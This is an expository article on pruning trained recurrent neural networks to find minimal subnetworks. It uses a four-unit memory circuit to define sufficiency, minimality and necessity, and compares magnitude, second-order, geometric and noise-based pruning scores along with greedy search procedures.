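# Pruning Trained Recurrent Networks to Find the Minimal Structure Behind Their Computations

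## Recurrent networks as graphs, and what "minimal" and "sufficient" mean

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed back on one another, so its state at each moment depends on its state a moment before. Engineers use such networks on data that arrive in sequence, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network performs a task. It usually leaves a connection between every pair of units, and it is hard to tell from the resulting table of numbers how the network works. Pruning means removing connections or whole units, most often to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Some researchers instead prune a trained network down to a part that still performs the task, draw that part as a graph, and try to read the computation from it.

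### From weights to a graph

The hidden state h(t) of a network with n units is the list of all n activities at step t. One rule produces the next state from the present one:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, and the matrix U holds the weights from the inputs to the units. W is an n-by-n matrix of weights between units. Its entry W_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, positive if j excites i and negative if j inhibits it. The vector b holds each unit's bias, a constant that raises or lowers its total input. The function f acts on each unit separately and is usually simple, such as replacing negative values with zero. After training, W, U and b stay fixed, while h changes from step to step.

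W defines a graph with a node for each unit and an arrow from j to i wherever W_ij is not zero. A nonzero diagonal entry is an arrow from a unit to itself. Pruning uses a mask m, a matrix of ones and zeros with the same shape as W. The pruned network runs on the entry-by-entry product m ⊙ W, which removes every weight where the mask is zero. Hemmer, Brenner and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Recurrent Network Topologies for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, use the mask itself to describe the graph, ignoring the sizes of the remaining weights. In their 50-unit networks, W has 2,500 entries, and the pruned graphs they analysed kept about 190.

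A mask can also remove whole units. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, give each unit a value z_i of one or zero and replace W_ij with z_i W_ij z_j, so a removed unit loses all its incoming and outgoing connections. They exempt the units that receive the stimulus and those that produce the output, because a search that could remove these units could meet its criterion with a network that no longer performs the task.

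A network of four units is enough to show most of what follows. Its job is to store one bit. Let f give 1 when a unit's total input is above zero, and 0 otherwise. An "on" pulse excites unit S, which then keeps itself active through a connection to itself. An "off" pulse excites two other units, A and C. Unit A inhibits S directly, while C excites a fourth unit, D, which inhibits S in its turn. The matrix W looks like this:

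| To ↓ / from → | S | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every pulse arrives with weight 1 and every unit has a bias of −0.5. Without a pulse, an active S receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and stays on, and an inactive S receives −0.5 and stays off. If an off pulse comes at step t, A switches on at t+1 and lowers the input to S to 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, so S is off at t+2. Along the chain, C switches on at t+1 and D at t+2, and S would go off at t+3. The task requires S to come on after an on pulse, stay on until the next off pulse, and be off within three steps of that off pulse, which allows for the chain's one extra step. Pulses arrive at least four steps apart.

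### Why feedback makes a weight's effect hard to predict

Activity passes through each layer of a feedforward network once, so each weight acts on it only once, whereas a weight in a recurrent network acts again at every time step, on activity it has already helped to shape.

If we leave out f, the inputs and the biases, then h(t) = Wᵗ h(0). To find the influence of unit j on unit i after t steps, we multiply the weights along each path of t arrows from j to i, then add up these products. A weight therefore enters the product for every path that crosses its arrow, and a path around a loop can cross that arrow many times. For example, after t steps, a lone unit with a self-connection of weight w has multiplied its activity by wᵗ. Over 50 steps, a weight of 0.9 shrinks the activity to about half a percent of its starting value, and a weight of 1.1 enlarges it 117 times. With f included, a weight's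 effect also depends on the state of the network when the weight acts. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, make the same contrast with feedforward networks, saying that the impact of a recurrent connection depends on loops of activity that are spread over the network and change with time.

Even in a network with loops, the effects of removing different weights can be roughly additive. Hemmer and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of atmospheric convection, and then removed weights singly and in pairs. Removing two weights together did about as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. How much one removal changes the effect of the next has to be measured for each network.

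Loops also give a network its attractors, which are states, cycles or more complex sets of states towards which its activity settles. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single stable states, continuous lines or rings of stable states, and limit cycles, in which activity repeats. The simplest case is a fixed point, a state h* that the update rule returns unchanged for a given input, so that h* = f(W h* + U x + b). *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) defines a fixed point's basin of attraction as the set of starting states from which the network converges to it.

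Without input, the four-unit network has two stable fixed points, one with only S active and one with every unit silent. The stored bit is encoded by which of the two the network is in. An off pulse moves the network from the first point's basin of attraction into the silent state's. The bit does not fade between pulses. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) describes the same property in model neurons with two stable states, which stay in either one indefinitely unless a large enough input disturbs them.

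A modest change to a weight can eliminate an attractor. A smoother unit that follows h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t)), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, has two stable active states, one positive and one negative, only if w is greater than 1. If w drops from 1.1 to 0.9, the activity decays to zero from any starting point. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) works out the corresponding boundary for a single unit that also has a bias and a rate of decay. Removing a connection can move a network across such a boundary, and the network then loses the ability to hold the memory rather than performing slightly worse.

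### Four definitions

A subnetwork is *sufficient* if it still performs the task to a stated standard after the rest of the network is removed. The full network is trivially sufficient. The four units S, A, C and D have sixteen subsets, five of which are sufficient for the storage task: {S, A}, {S, A, C}, {S, A, D}, {S, C, D} and {S, A, C, D}.

A sufficient subnetwork is *minimal* if removing any single part makes it fail. Two of the five are minimal, {S, A} and {S, C, D}. The *minimum* subnetwork is the smallest sufficient one, which here is {S, A}. Counting connections instead of units gives the same answer, since {S, A} needs two entries of W and {S, C, D} needs three.

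Pruning this network one unit at a time will miss the minimum if A is removed first. Without A, S switches off one step later, which the standard allows, but removing any one of S, C or D then breaks the task. The pruning stops at three units, although two would have been enough. Removing C or D first leads to the two-unit minimum, {S, A}. Search procedures differ in how well they avoid stopping too early in this way.

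A part is *necessary* if removing it alone from the full network makes the task fail. By this test only S is necessary. If A is removed, the chain through C and D still switches S off, and if C or D is removed, A still does. But once pruning has reduced the network to {S, C, D}, removing any of the three makes the task fail. A pruned network's failure without C therefore isn't evidence that the original network needed C.

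Mahdavi and colleagues have a measure that picks out this kind of backup. Write L(R) for the loss of performance after removing a set of units R. For two further units i and j, they compute

γ = L(R) + L(R ∪ {i, j}) − L(R ∪ {i}) − L(R ∪ {j})

Score a pass as 0 and a failure as 1. Starting from the full network, A and C give 0 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The positive value means that either can be removed, but not both. After A is removed, C and D give 0 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because removing either one already makes the network fail. Such backups also occur outside toy examples. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found them in GPT-2 small, an early language model that is not recurrent. When either of two connections could do a job, cutting one barely changed the output.

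The definition of minimal given above covers only single removals, which can be misleading. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this local minimality and illustrate its weakness with six components, v1 to v6, that take two binary inputs, x1 and x2. The network combines the components' outputs by exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v1 computes x2, v2 and v3 both compute x1, and the outputs of v4, v5 and v6 cancel out, so the network returns x2. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal because removing any one of the three makes some outputs wrong. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is correct by itself.

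In the same example, removing v2 from the full network breaks it, because nothing then cancels v3. In the ordinary sense v2 is therefore necessary, even though v1 alone would be sufficient. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish the parts a network needs in its current configuration from a necessary circuit, which they define as a set that shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit. Under this stricter definition v2 is not necessary, because v1 alone is a sufficient circuit that excludes it. In the storage network, S is necessary, and so is the pair {A, C}, although neither A nor C is necessary by itself.

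These oddities disappear if sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a sufficient subnetwork never makes it insufficient. Hadad and colleagues prove that removing parts one at a time then ends in a circuit that stops being sufficient if any part or group of parts is removed. That circuit still may not be the minimum. Sufficiency is monotonic in the storage task as stated, yet pruning can end at {S, C, D}. Sufficiency also isn't always monotonic in a recurrent network. Suppose the tests allowed an on pulse two steps after an off pulse. S and A would handle it correctly, but the full network would miss the on pulse because D would be inhibiting S when it arrived.

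### What the definitions depend on

Whether any of the four words applies to a network depends on more than the network. Mahdavi and colleagues treat sufficiency as a property of the model, task, removal method, performance measure and testing procedure together. Changing any of these can change whether the network counts as sufficient.

Which circuits count as minimal or sufficient depends on the task. In a simulation of the fly's nerve cord, Mahdavi and colleagues changed only the task and searched again. The best circuits they found for the two tasks kept 155 and 149 neurons, most of which the search was not allowed to remove. Of the eleven removable neurons that appeared in either circuit, only three appeared in both. The performance standard matters just as much. If the storage task allowed no extra delay, {S, C, D} would no longer be sufficient and A would become necessary, even with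 every weight unchanged.

Test inputs are easier to overlook. If no test includes an off pulse, S alone passes. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured a case involving a classifier's inputs rather than its connections, but the same logic applies. The classifier recognises digits from sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but preserving them on all 4¹⁶ possible inputs (about 4.3 billion) takes fifteen. Hadad and colleagues found a similar gap inside networks that classify handwritten digits. Circuits checked only on sampled inputs averaged 12.6 neurons, and just 19% of them stayed faithful throughout a small region around those inputs. Circuits certified over the whole region averaged 15.8 neurons.

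The result can also depend on how a unit is removed. Researchers usually fix the unit at zero, but some hold it at its average activity instead, because it may seldom be at zero in normal operation. Holding A at a constant 0.3 would subtract 0.6 from the input to S at every step, so S could no longer keep itself on, and A would look necessary. Whether a circuit is sufficient can depend on the network around it. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a paper on language models, counts a circuit as sufficient if it produces the behaviour when added to some minimal base network, which may be empty.

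Retraining changes what the minimum means. Senthil and Chaudhuri prune once and test the network as it stands. Hemmer and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their initial values after each round of pruning and train again. In the storage network, retraining could give the off pulse a direct weight of −2 onto S, and the minimum would fall from two units to one. The new minimum would correctly describe what a single unit can learn to do, but not how the original trained network switches its bit off, which always involves A or the chain.

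### Why expect a pruned network to be easier to understand?

Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, already proposed trimming feedforward networks partly so that people could describe them with a few rules instead of an enormous number of parameters. They suggested that, for this purpose, a simple network that is right in 95% of cases might be preferable to a complex one that is always right. In one of their tests, a network sorted pictures of trains into eastbound and westbound using seven features. When trimmed to two inputs, it kept a pair of features that was enough for a simple rule in all 100 runs, but there were two such pairs, and a run could end with either. Hadad and colleagues describe the preference for smaller circuits as a common convention in the field, which is fair, since it is more often assumed than tested.

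The convention assumes that networks may implement their abilities in small subnetworks, an idea Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit hypothesis. For pruned recurrent networks, this means that a few identifiable connections carry out the computation and the rest are unnecessary. The storage network was built this way, so its mechanism is clear from four arrows. A trained network might instead spread its computation over many weights that mean little individually, and the few left after pruning could then be as hard to understand as the original network. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) reports a discouraging early test, which pruned ResNet-50, a large feedforward image classifier, in steps of 20% and scored at each step how well its units matched recognisable visual concepts. Pruning did not improve the scores, and they began to fall only when enough weights had been removed that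 accuracy fell too.

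## Scoring which connections matter

Pruning can show how a network computes only if it keeps the right connections. The direct way to check whether a network needs a connection is to remove it and test the network again. That takes one test per connection, and some of the networks below have 261,632 connections. Single removals can also miss connections that back each other up, as in the storage network, and testing every pair would take about 34 billion more tests. Researchers therefore rank connections by an importance score, a number that estimates how much removing a connection would change the network. Depending on the score, that change may be a rise in the network's error, a shift in its activity or a distortion of its attractor, so a connection may rank high on one score and low on another.

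### Weight magnitude

The simplest score is the absolute value of the weight, |w_ij|. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first, on the assumption that a small weight adds little to the input of the unit it reaches. The method needs no data or simulation.

Magnitude pruning can break the storage network. The network's four weights are 1, 1, −2 and −2, so pruning starts with one of the two weights of 1. One of these is S's connection to itself, and without it the network loses the stored bit after a single step. The two weights of −2 rank highest, although the network would still work if either one were removed.

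### Second-order scores

In the early 1990s, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, replaced the size of a weight with an estimate of how much the network's error would rise without it. They called their method Optimal Brain Surgeon, or OBS. Let w be the list of all weights and E the error on the training data. A small change δw in the weights changes the error by approximately

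δE ≈ gᵀ δw + ½ δwᵀ H δw

Here g holds the slope of the error along each weight. The Hessian matrix H holds the second derivatives, which describe how the error surface curves and how changing one weight alters the slope along another. At the end of successful training the slopes are close to zero, so only the second term matters. Deleting weight q means setting δw_q = −w_q while the other weights remain free to move. Choosing the movement that raises the error least gives two results:

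L_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹ e_q

L_q is the importance score of weight q. The second formula gives the adjustment to all the weights, where e_q selects column q of the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. OBS deletes the weight with the lowest score, adjusts the rest, recomputes H⁻¹ and repeats.

A three-weight example shows how OBS differs from magnitude pruning. Let w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 0.5, and let H have ones on its diagonal, 0.9 in the two entries that link w₁ and w₂, and zeros elsewhere. The 0.9 means that w₁ and w₂ do nearly the same job. Magnitude pruning deletes w₃ because it is the smallest weight. Optimal Brain Damage, an earlier method that ignores the off-diagonal entries, also deletes w₃, because it scores the three weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0.125. OBS scores them 0.095, 0.095 and 0.125, so it deletes w₁ (or equally w₂) and raises the other from 1 to 1.9, which makes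 up for most of what the deleted weight did.

Hassibi and Stork point out that magnitude pruning assumes the error surface curves equally in every direction, with no interaction between weights. In every problem they examined, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which measure those interactions, were large. They trained a nine-weight feedforward network to compute exclusive-or, then compared deleting one weight by magnitude, by Optimal Brain Damage and by OBS. Each method chose a different weight. The network could not relearn the task after the deletions made by magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage, while OBS brought the error back to zero without retraining, through its adjustment of the remaining weights. On a benchmark generated from logical rules, OBS cut a network from 58 weights to 14 with no loss of accuracy, and they considered the result simple enough to recover the rules from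 it.

The Hessian is harder to compute for a recurrent network because each weight acts at every time step. In *Recurrent Networks*, Pedersen and Hansen worked out the derivatives step by step through time and used them to prune a small network that forecasts sunspot numbers. The network started with four hidden units and took the last four values of the series as inputs. OBS removed three of these inputs, so the network had to carry information about the past in its recurrent connections. A single input pulse then affected its output for about 12 steps, roughly the period of the sunspot cycle. This was one pruning run on one series, but it is an early example of pruning showing where a recurrent network keeps its memory.

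Pedersen and Hansen also plotted the training cost against a single weight between two hidden units. With only a light penalty on large weights, the curve was complicated, and a stronger penalty smoothed it. The score uses the curvature at a weight's trained value to estimate how much the training cost would change if the weight were set to zero. That estimate may be badly wrong on a rugged surface, such as that of the bistable unit in the previous section, which loses its memory abruptly when its self-connection falls below 1.

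A recent version, *SparseSSM* (Tuo and Wang, 2025), uses less computation to handle the repeated use of each weight. It prunes Mamba, a family of language models built around recurrent modules. In these modules each state element has its own decay parameter and does not mix with the others, so removing one parameter doesn't require adjusting the rest. The method scores each parameter by multiplying its square by the squared activity of its state element. It computes the scores separately at every time step, lists the lowest-scoring parameters for each step, and removes those that appear on the most lists. Removing half of these parameters without further training left accuracy unchanged on most of the paper's reasoning tests.

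For a fully connected recurrent network with 261,632 weights, the full Hessian would have about 68 billion entries. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) describes a way around this for feedforward networks, which is to apply OBS to one layer at a time. Senthil and Chaudhuri adapted it into what they call recurrent OBS by treating a single time step as the layer. The quantity to preserve is W r, the input that the units send one another when their activities are r. The score then becomes

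s_ij = w_ij² / [S⁻¹]_jj

where S is a table of the average products of the units' activities, collected while the network performs its task. For 512 units it has only 512 rows and columns. If other units' activities closely predict that of unit j, then [S⁻¹]_jj is large and j's outgoing connections score low. The adjustment step shifts the lost input onto those other units. Because the calculation covers one step, it leaves out how far an error grows or fades as the network feeds it back to itself.

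### The geometric score

Hemmer and colleagues wanted a score suited to networks that imitate a dynamical system. They train a network on a recorded time series and then let it run by itself. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states soon drift far apart, so even an excellent imitation will eventually stop matching the recording moment by moment. They therefore compare how much time the network and the original system spend in each region of the space of possible states.

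The first step is to divide that space into cells. For a system with three variables, Hemmer and colleagues cut each axis into 30 intervals, which gives 27,000 cells. They then record the fraction of time p_k that the true system spends in cell k and the fraction q_k that the network spends there. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch:

KL = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. A weight's importance is the absolute difference between the KL divergence of the complete network and the KL divergence after removing that weight.

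Suppose there are only two cells, one for each wing of the butterfly-shaped Lorenz attractor, and that both the true system and the full network spend half their time in each. If removing weight 1 makes the network split its time 90 to 10, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.51, so the weight's score is 0.51. If removing weight 2 changes the split only to 55 to 45, its score is 0.005 and pruning removes it first. Because the score is the absolute value of the change, a weight whose removal improves the imitation also, oddly, counts as important.

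The score measures damage directly instead of estimating it from a formula, so it needs a new simulation for each weight. Hemmer and colleagues say this generally takes too much computation for everyday pruning, and they used the score mainly to find out which connections such networks need.

They tested it on the Lorenz system with ordinary and heavy measurement noise, on two other chaotic systems (Rössler and a five-variable Lorenz-96 model), on a model of a neuron that fires in bursts, and on recordings of a human heartbeat. After each round of pruning, they reset and retrained the network. Pruning by magnitude did little better than removing weights at random. The two did not differ significantly in five of ten statistical comparisons, and random removal was better in one of the other five. Geometric pruning beat random removal in all ten. For some systems, it removed up to 95% of the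 weights with little loss.

Geometric pruning also had the advantage on the second measure in the ten comparisons, the difference between the frequencies present in the true and the generated series. This matters because a method that prunes by KL divergence might be expected to do well when judged by KL divergence, whereas the frequency measure played no part in the pruning. The advantage also appeared in forecasts 20 steps ahead, in smaller networks and in two other types of recurrent network. One of these was the LSTM, whose units have gates that control what they store, forget and pass on. There, geometric pruning removed the recurrent weights of all three kinds of gate and kept those that feed the stored content, a pattern we would have no reason to expect from the weights' magnitudes.

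### Noise-prune

Both OBS and the geometric score require calculations over the whole network. Moore and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Using noise to probe recurrent neural network structure and prune synapses*, looked for a rule that a brain might use, in which each connection depends only on what is measurable at its two ends. Their rule, noise-prune, starts by adding random noise to every unit and recording how the activities fluctuate. Let C_ii be the variance of unit i and C_ij the covariance of units i and j, which is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. (This C has nothing to do with the unit C of the storage network.) The rule keeps the connection from j to i with probability

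p_ij = K w_ij (C_ii + C_jj − 2C_ij) if the weight is positive

p_ij = K |w_ij| (C_ii + C_jj + 2C_ij) if the weight is negative

Any value above 1 counts as 1. The constant K sets how many connections survive overall. The rule divides the weight of each surviving connection by p_ij and sets all other weights to zero.

If a connection has a positive weight of 0.5, with K = 1, both variances equal to 1 and a covariance of 0.8, then p = 0.5 × (1 + 1 − 1.6) = 0.2. The connection has a one in five chance of being kept, and if it is kept, its weight becomes 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Its average weight over many draws is still 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. If the covariance is 0 instead, then p = 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the connection is always kept, with its weight unchanged.

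The bracket in the first formula is the variance of the difference between the two activities. Two units that fluctuate almost in step have probably received the same signal by several routes, so the direct connection adds little. A negative weight reverses the expected pattern, since inhibition should push the two units in opposite directions. With a weight of −0.5 and a covariance of 0.8, the formula gives 1.8, which counts as 1, so the rule keeps the connection because the units rise together despite the inhibition between them.

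### Where the formula comes from, and what it guarantees

The formula comes from spectral graph sparsification, which removes edges from a graph while preserving its spectrum, the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes it. Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava had shown how to do this by keeping each edge with a suitable probability and strengthening the edges that remain. Moore and Chaudhuri applied the idea to linear networks whose activity x follows dx/dt = −M x + input. The diagonal of M holds each unit's leak, the rate at which its activity fades by itself, and the other entries are the weights with their signs reversed. The eigenvalues of M are the rates at which different patterns of activity fade, so preserving them preserves the network's dynamics.

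The argument has two steps. First, write M as a sum of small matrices, one for each connection. Keeping each piece with probability p and dividing the kept ones by p leaves the sum unchanged on average. A theorem about random matrices (the matrix Chernoff bound) states that the sum will also be close to M in almost every draw, provided that no single piece can become too large relative to M. To equalise the largest possible sizes, the probability for a positive weight must be proportional to

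w_ij ([M⁻¹]_ii + [M⁻¹]_jj − 2[M⁻¹]_ij)

If each connection is treated as a wire whose conductance is its weight, the bracket corresponds to the effective resistance between i and j, which is the resistance measured between them through the whole circuit. If a wire of conductance w is the only route between them, the resistance is 1/w and the product of conductance and resistance is 1. If nine other routes conduct equally well, the product falls to 0.1.

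Second, the needed entries of M⁻¹ can be estimated from activity at the two ends of a connection, although inverting M normally requires information about the whole network. When independent noise of variance σ² drives a symmetric network, the covariance matrix of its activity is C = (σ²/2) M⁻¹. The variances of the two connected neurons and their covariance therefore provide the three numbers needed.

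About 4N log(N)/ε² connections are enough to keep every eigenvalue within a fraction ε of its original value with high probability. For ε = 0.5, this is about 22% of all possible connections in a network of 1,000 units and about 3% in one of 10,000, so the guarantee is more useful for larger networks.

The result holds only if M is symmetric and diagonally dominant. Symmetry means that i influences j exactly as strongly as j influences i. The proof requires this because each small matrix couples its two units equally in both directions, and because C is proportional to M⁻¹ only when M is symmetric. Diagonal dominance means that each unit's leak is at least as large as the sum of the sizes of its weights. The leak must be this large because every small matrix that includes the unit uses up part of it. Moore and Chaudhuri extend the result to networks whose units replace negative input with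 zero, under the same two conditions.

Networks that perform memory tasks rarely meet the conditions for this guarantee. If every unit's leak is strictly larger than its combined weights, the network has a single resting state for a given input, so it cannot store a bit as the four-unit network does. The task-trained networks of Senthil and Chaudhuri clearly do not meet the conditions. Their connections are directed, and on average their recurrent feedback was already strong enough before pruning to push activity away from the silent state. Moore and Chaudhuri found that noise-prune preserved the responses of some networks with asymmetric connections, and did so better than sampling by weight alone, but those networks had random weights and performed no task.

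### Performance on cognitive tasks

Senthil and Chaudhuri ran the missing test on 24 networks of 512 units, training three on each of eight tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. In a typical trial, the network receives stimuli marking positions on a ring, stores or compares them across a delay, and outputs a sequence of positions. The researchers then pruned each network once, removing between 10% and 80% of its recurrent connections, and tested it without retraining. They report retention, which is accuracy after pruning divided by accuracy before. Guessing gives a retention of about 0.1.

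| Pruning rule | Average, 10–80% removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-prune, strengthening capped at 3.7 times | 0.889 | 0.886 | 0.420 |
| Noise-prune | 0.862 | 0.827 | 0.381 |
| Magnitude, with sampling and rescaling | 0.856 | 0.815 | 0.379 |
| Recurrent OBS | 0.799 | 0.725 | 0.138 |
| Noise-prune score, without sampling or rescaling | 0.748 | 0.582 | 0.147 |
| Magnitude | 0.689 | 0.416 | 0.088 |
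| Random | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Over the whole range, noise-prune's average advantage was 0.174 over magnitude pruning, 0.063 over recurrent OBS and 0.769 over random removal. It beat magnitude pruning and random removal on all eight tasks and recurrent OBS on seven. Noise-prune and recurrent OBS perform about equally until half the connections are removed, so the lead over OBS comes entirely from heavier pruning. The comparison also used a restricted form of OBS. The original method recomputes the Hessian after every deletion, but Senthil and Chaudhuri computed it once to match noise-prune's single pass. They acknowledge that repeated passes might improve OBS.

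The lower rows help separate the effect of the score from the effect of how it is used to prune. When the lowest-scoring connections are removed and the others are left unchanged, the noise-based score beats magnitude by only 0.060. Magnitude gains 0.168 when its values are used as survival probabilities and the surviving connections are strengthened to match. It then comes within 0.006 of noise-prune, a difference that is not statistically significant. Most of noise-prune's advantage over plain magnitude therefore comes from sampling and rescaling, and less from the covariances. Noise still matters for estimating the covariances. When Senthil and Chaudhuri estimated them from task activity alone, average retention fell from 0.862 to 0.756.

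Senthil and Chaudhuri attribute the advantage of random sampling over ranking to redundancy. Suppose ten connections do the same necessary job. Each scores low because the other nine could replace it, so a ranking with a fixed threshold removes all ten. If each instead survives with probability 0.2 and survivors become five times as strong, about two remain and do the work of all ten. The two weights of −2 in the storage network are redundant in this way.

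Noise-prune does best in the 80% column, but a retention of 0.381 means the network is mostly broken. At 50% removal its retention is 0.942, which might be sufficient, but the network still has about 130,000 connections. Pruning once with a good score, without retraining, does not reduce a network of this size to a circuit that a person could follow.

### Why do the two studies disagree about magnitude?

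Hemmer and colleagues found that scoring connections by magnitude was hardly better than chance. In Senthil and Chaudhuri's networks it was far better than chance, with an average retention of 0.689 compared with 0.093. The experiments differ in several ways, and neither study varies those differences one at a time, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

Retraining is the obvious candidate explanation. Random removal weakens the total input that units receive from one another, and a network tested immediately after pruning cannot compensate. In Senthil and Chaudhuri's controls, multiplying all the surviving connections by one common factor to restore the lost input raised average retention after random removal from 0.093 to 0.645, not far below plain magnitude. Retraining could provide this compensation and more to every network in Hemmer and colleagues' experiments, whichever rule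 had pruned it, and so shrink magnitude's lead over random removal.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. In the single-weight removals described earlier, Hemmer and colleagues did no retraining and still found almost no relation between a weight's size and the damage its removal caused.

The task and the measure of success may explain the rest. A network that imitates a chaotic system runs without any input to correct it, and the KL divergence registers every lasting change in the shape of its attractor, which small weights could easily affect. The cognitive tasks give the network new stimuli on each trial and score its answer as one of 15 positions, so its activity can drift quite far before the answer changes. Network size may also matter. Hemmer and colleagues' main networks had 50 or 100 units, and a 512-unit network trained on a single task could have many more small weights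 that do nothing. Pruning the chaotic-system networks once and testing them without retraining, under both measures, would help decide between these explanations.

Until then, neither result supports a general conclusion about magnitude. Results from other kinds of network are similarly mixed, and Laudari and Adhikari (2026) note in *Rethinking Reservoir Pruning* that elaborate scores do not always beat simple ones.

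### What rescaling does to the surviving weights

The rules that preserve performance best also change the weights they keep, and this affects what anyone can read from the result. For a positive weight whose survival probability is below 1, noise-prune leaves

w_ij / p_ij = 1 / (K (C_ii + C_jj − 2C_ij))

The size of the original weight has cancelled out. In the worked example, a weight of 0.5 became 2.5. A weight of 0.1 between two units with the same variances and covariance has a survival probability of only 0.04, but if it survives, it also becomes 2.5. A thick arrow in the pruned graph therefore shows that two units fluctuated together, not that training made their connection strong. The effect is stronger when magnitude is the score, because every surviving connection whose survival probability was below 1 ends up with the same absolute weight, 1/K, and only the sign is sure to match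 the original.

When noise-prune removed 70% of connections, it multiplied the typical surviving weight by 2.3, but the largest factor in each network averaged 872. Weights enlarged this much can destabilise a network, and Senthil and Chaudhuri found that capping the factor at 3.7 improved average retention by 0.027. The cap also keeps weights closer to their trained values, which makes the pruned network somewhat easier to compare with the original.

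In noise-prune, the new weights of the surviving connections matter as well as their pattern. When Senthil and Chaudhuri sampled connections with the same probabilities but multiplied all the survivors by one common factor instead of individual ones, average retention was 0.092 with one choice of factor and 0.302 with another. The pattern also depends partly on chance, because a second draw from the same probabilities would keep a different few connections from any redundant group. A connection's absence from the pruned network is therefore weak evidence that the original network did not use it.

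A rescaled network is not a sufficient subnetwork of the original in the sense defined earlier, because its weights have changed. It shows that a sparser network with related connections can do the task. The same is true of networks pruned with OBS, which changed a weight of 1 to 1.9 in the three-weight example, and of any network retrained after pruning. Plain magnitude pruning and the noise-based score used as a ranking leave the remaining weights at their trained values, so each one can be compared directly with the original. The noise-based ranking was the better of these two, and with 60% of connections removed it retained 0.582 of the original accuracy, compared with 0.827 for the version that rescales.

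## Searching for the smallest network that still works

An importance score puts a network's connections in order, but it does not settle how far down the list to cut. The surest way to find the smallest sufficient subnetwork is to test every subset of the network's parts. That takes 16 tests for the four-unit storage network and about 10¹⁵ for a network of 50 units. For 512 units, the number of tests has 155 digits. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, of which four are common:

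| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot removal | Trained network, scores, fraction to remove | A mask, which may or may not be sufficient | One round of scoring |
| Greedy deletion | Trained network, pass-or-fail test, order of parts | A mask that passes the test | At least one test per part |
| Learned mask | Trained network with frozen weights, task, penalty on size | A mask that does well on the task | One more training run |
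| Train, prune and reset | Untrained network, scores, fraction to remove per round | A mask and a new set of trained weights | One full training run per round |

### One-shot removal

One-shot removal, the method Senthil and Chaudhuri used, scores every connection, removes the lowest-scoring fraction and stops. Because it doesn't check task performance along the way, the pruned network may no longer do the task, or it may keep far more connections than the task needs.

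A binary search can improve the choice of fraction. The network passes with no connections removed and fails with all of them removed, so somewhere in the ranking a pass turns into a fail. Testing the halfway point shows which half to search next, and repeating this finds such a point among 261,632 connections in 18 tests.

Adolfi and colleagues call the result quasi-minimal. It contains at least one part whose removal would break it, but it may also contain many useless parts. Suppose we rank the storage network's units from least to most important as C, A, D, S. The network still works without C but fails without both C and A, so the search returns {S, A, D}. Removing A would break this network, but D does nothing because C is no longer there to drive it.

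### Greedy deletion and the order of removal

Greedy deletion tests the task after every removal:

1. Put the network's parts in some order.
2. Remove the next part and test the network.
3. If the network passes, leave the part out. If it fails, put the part back.
4. Continue until every part has had a turn.

A thorough version goes through the remaining parts repeatedly and stops when a whole pass removes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends in a minimal subnetwork. At worst, each pass removes only one part, which would mean 131,328 tests for 512 units, or about 34 billion for their connections.

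One pass is enough if sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that a network cannot pass the test if a larger network containing it fails. The search puts a part back only when the network fails without it. The network at that point is at least as large as the final one, so removing the part from the final network would also make it fail.

The order in which greedy deletion tries the units determines which minimal subnetwork it finds. In the storage network, it removes A only if it tries A before both C and D. This happens in 8 of the 24 possible orders, which all end at {S, C, D}. The other 16 reach the minimum, {S, A}. Scoring each unit by the effect of removing it alone would not help to choose a good order, because A, C and D tie.

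An easy safeguard is to run the search in several orders and keep the smallest network, which also shows how much the result varies. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searches in language models find structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation, and warns against treating any one of them as the circuit for a task.

Without monotonicity, greedy deletion may miss the smallest working set of components whatever order it follows. In Hadad and colleagues' exclusive-or example, v2 and v3 cancel each other, as do v4 and v5, and v6 always gives 0. Greedy deletion can remove v6, but removing any one of the other five makes some outputs wrong. It always stops at five components, although v1 alone would be enough.

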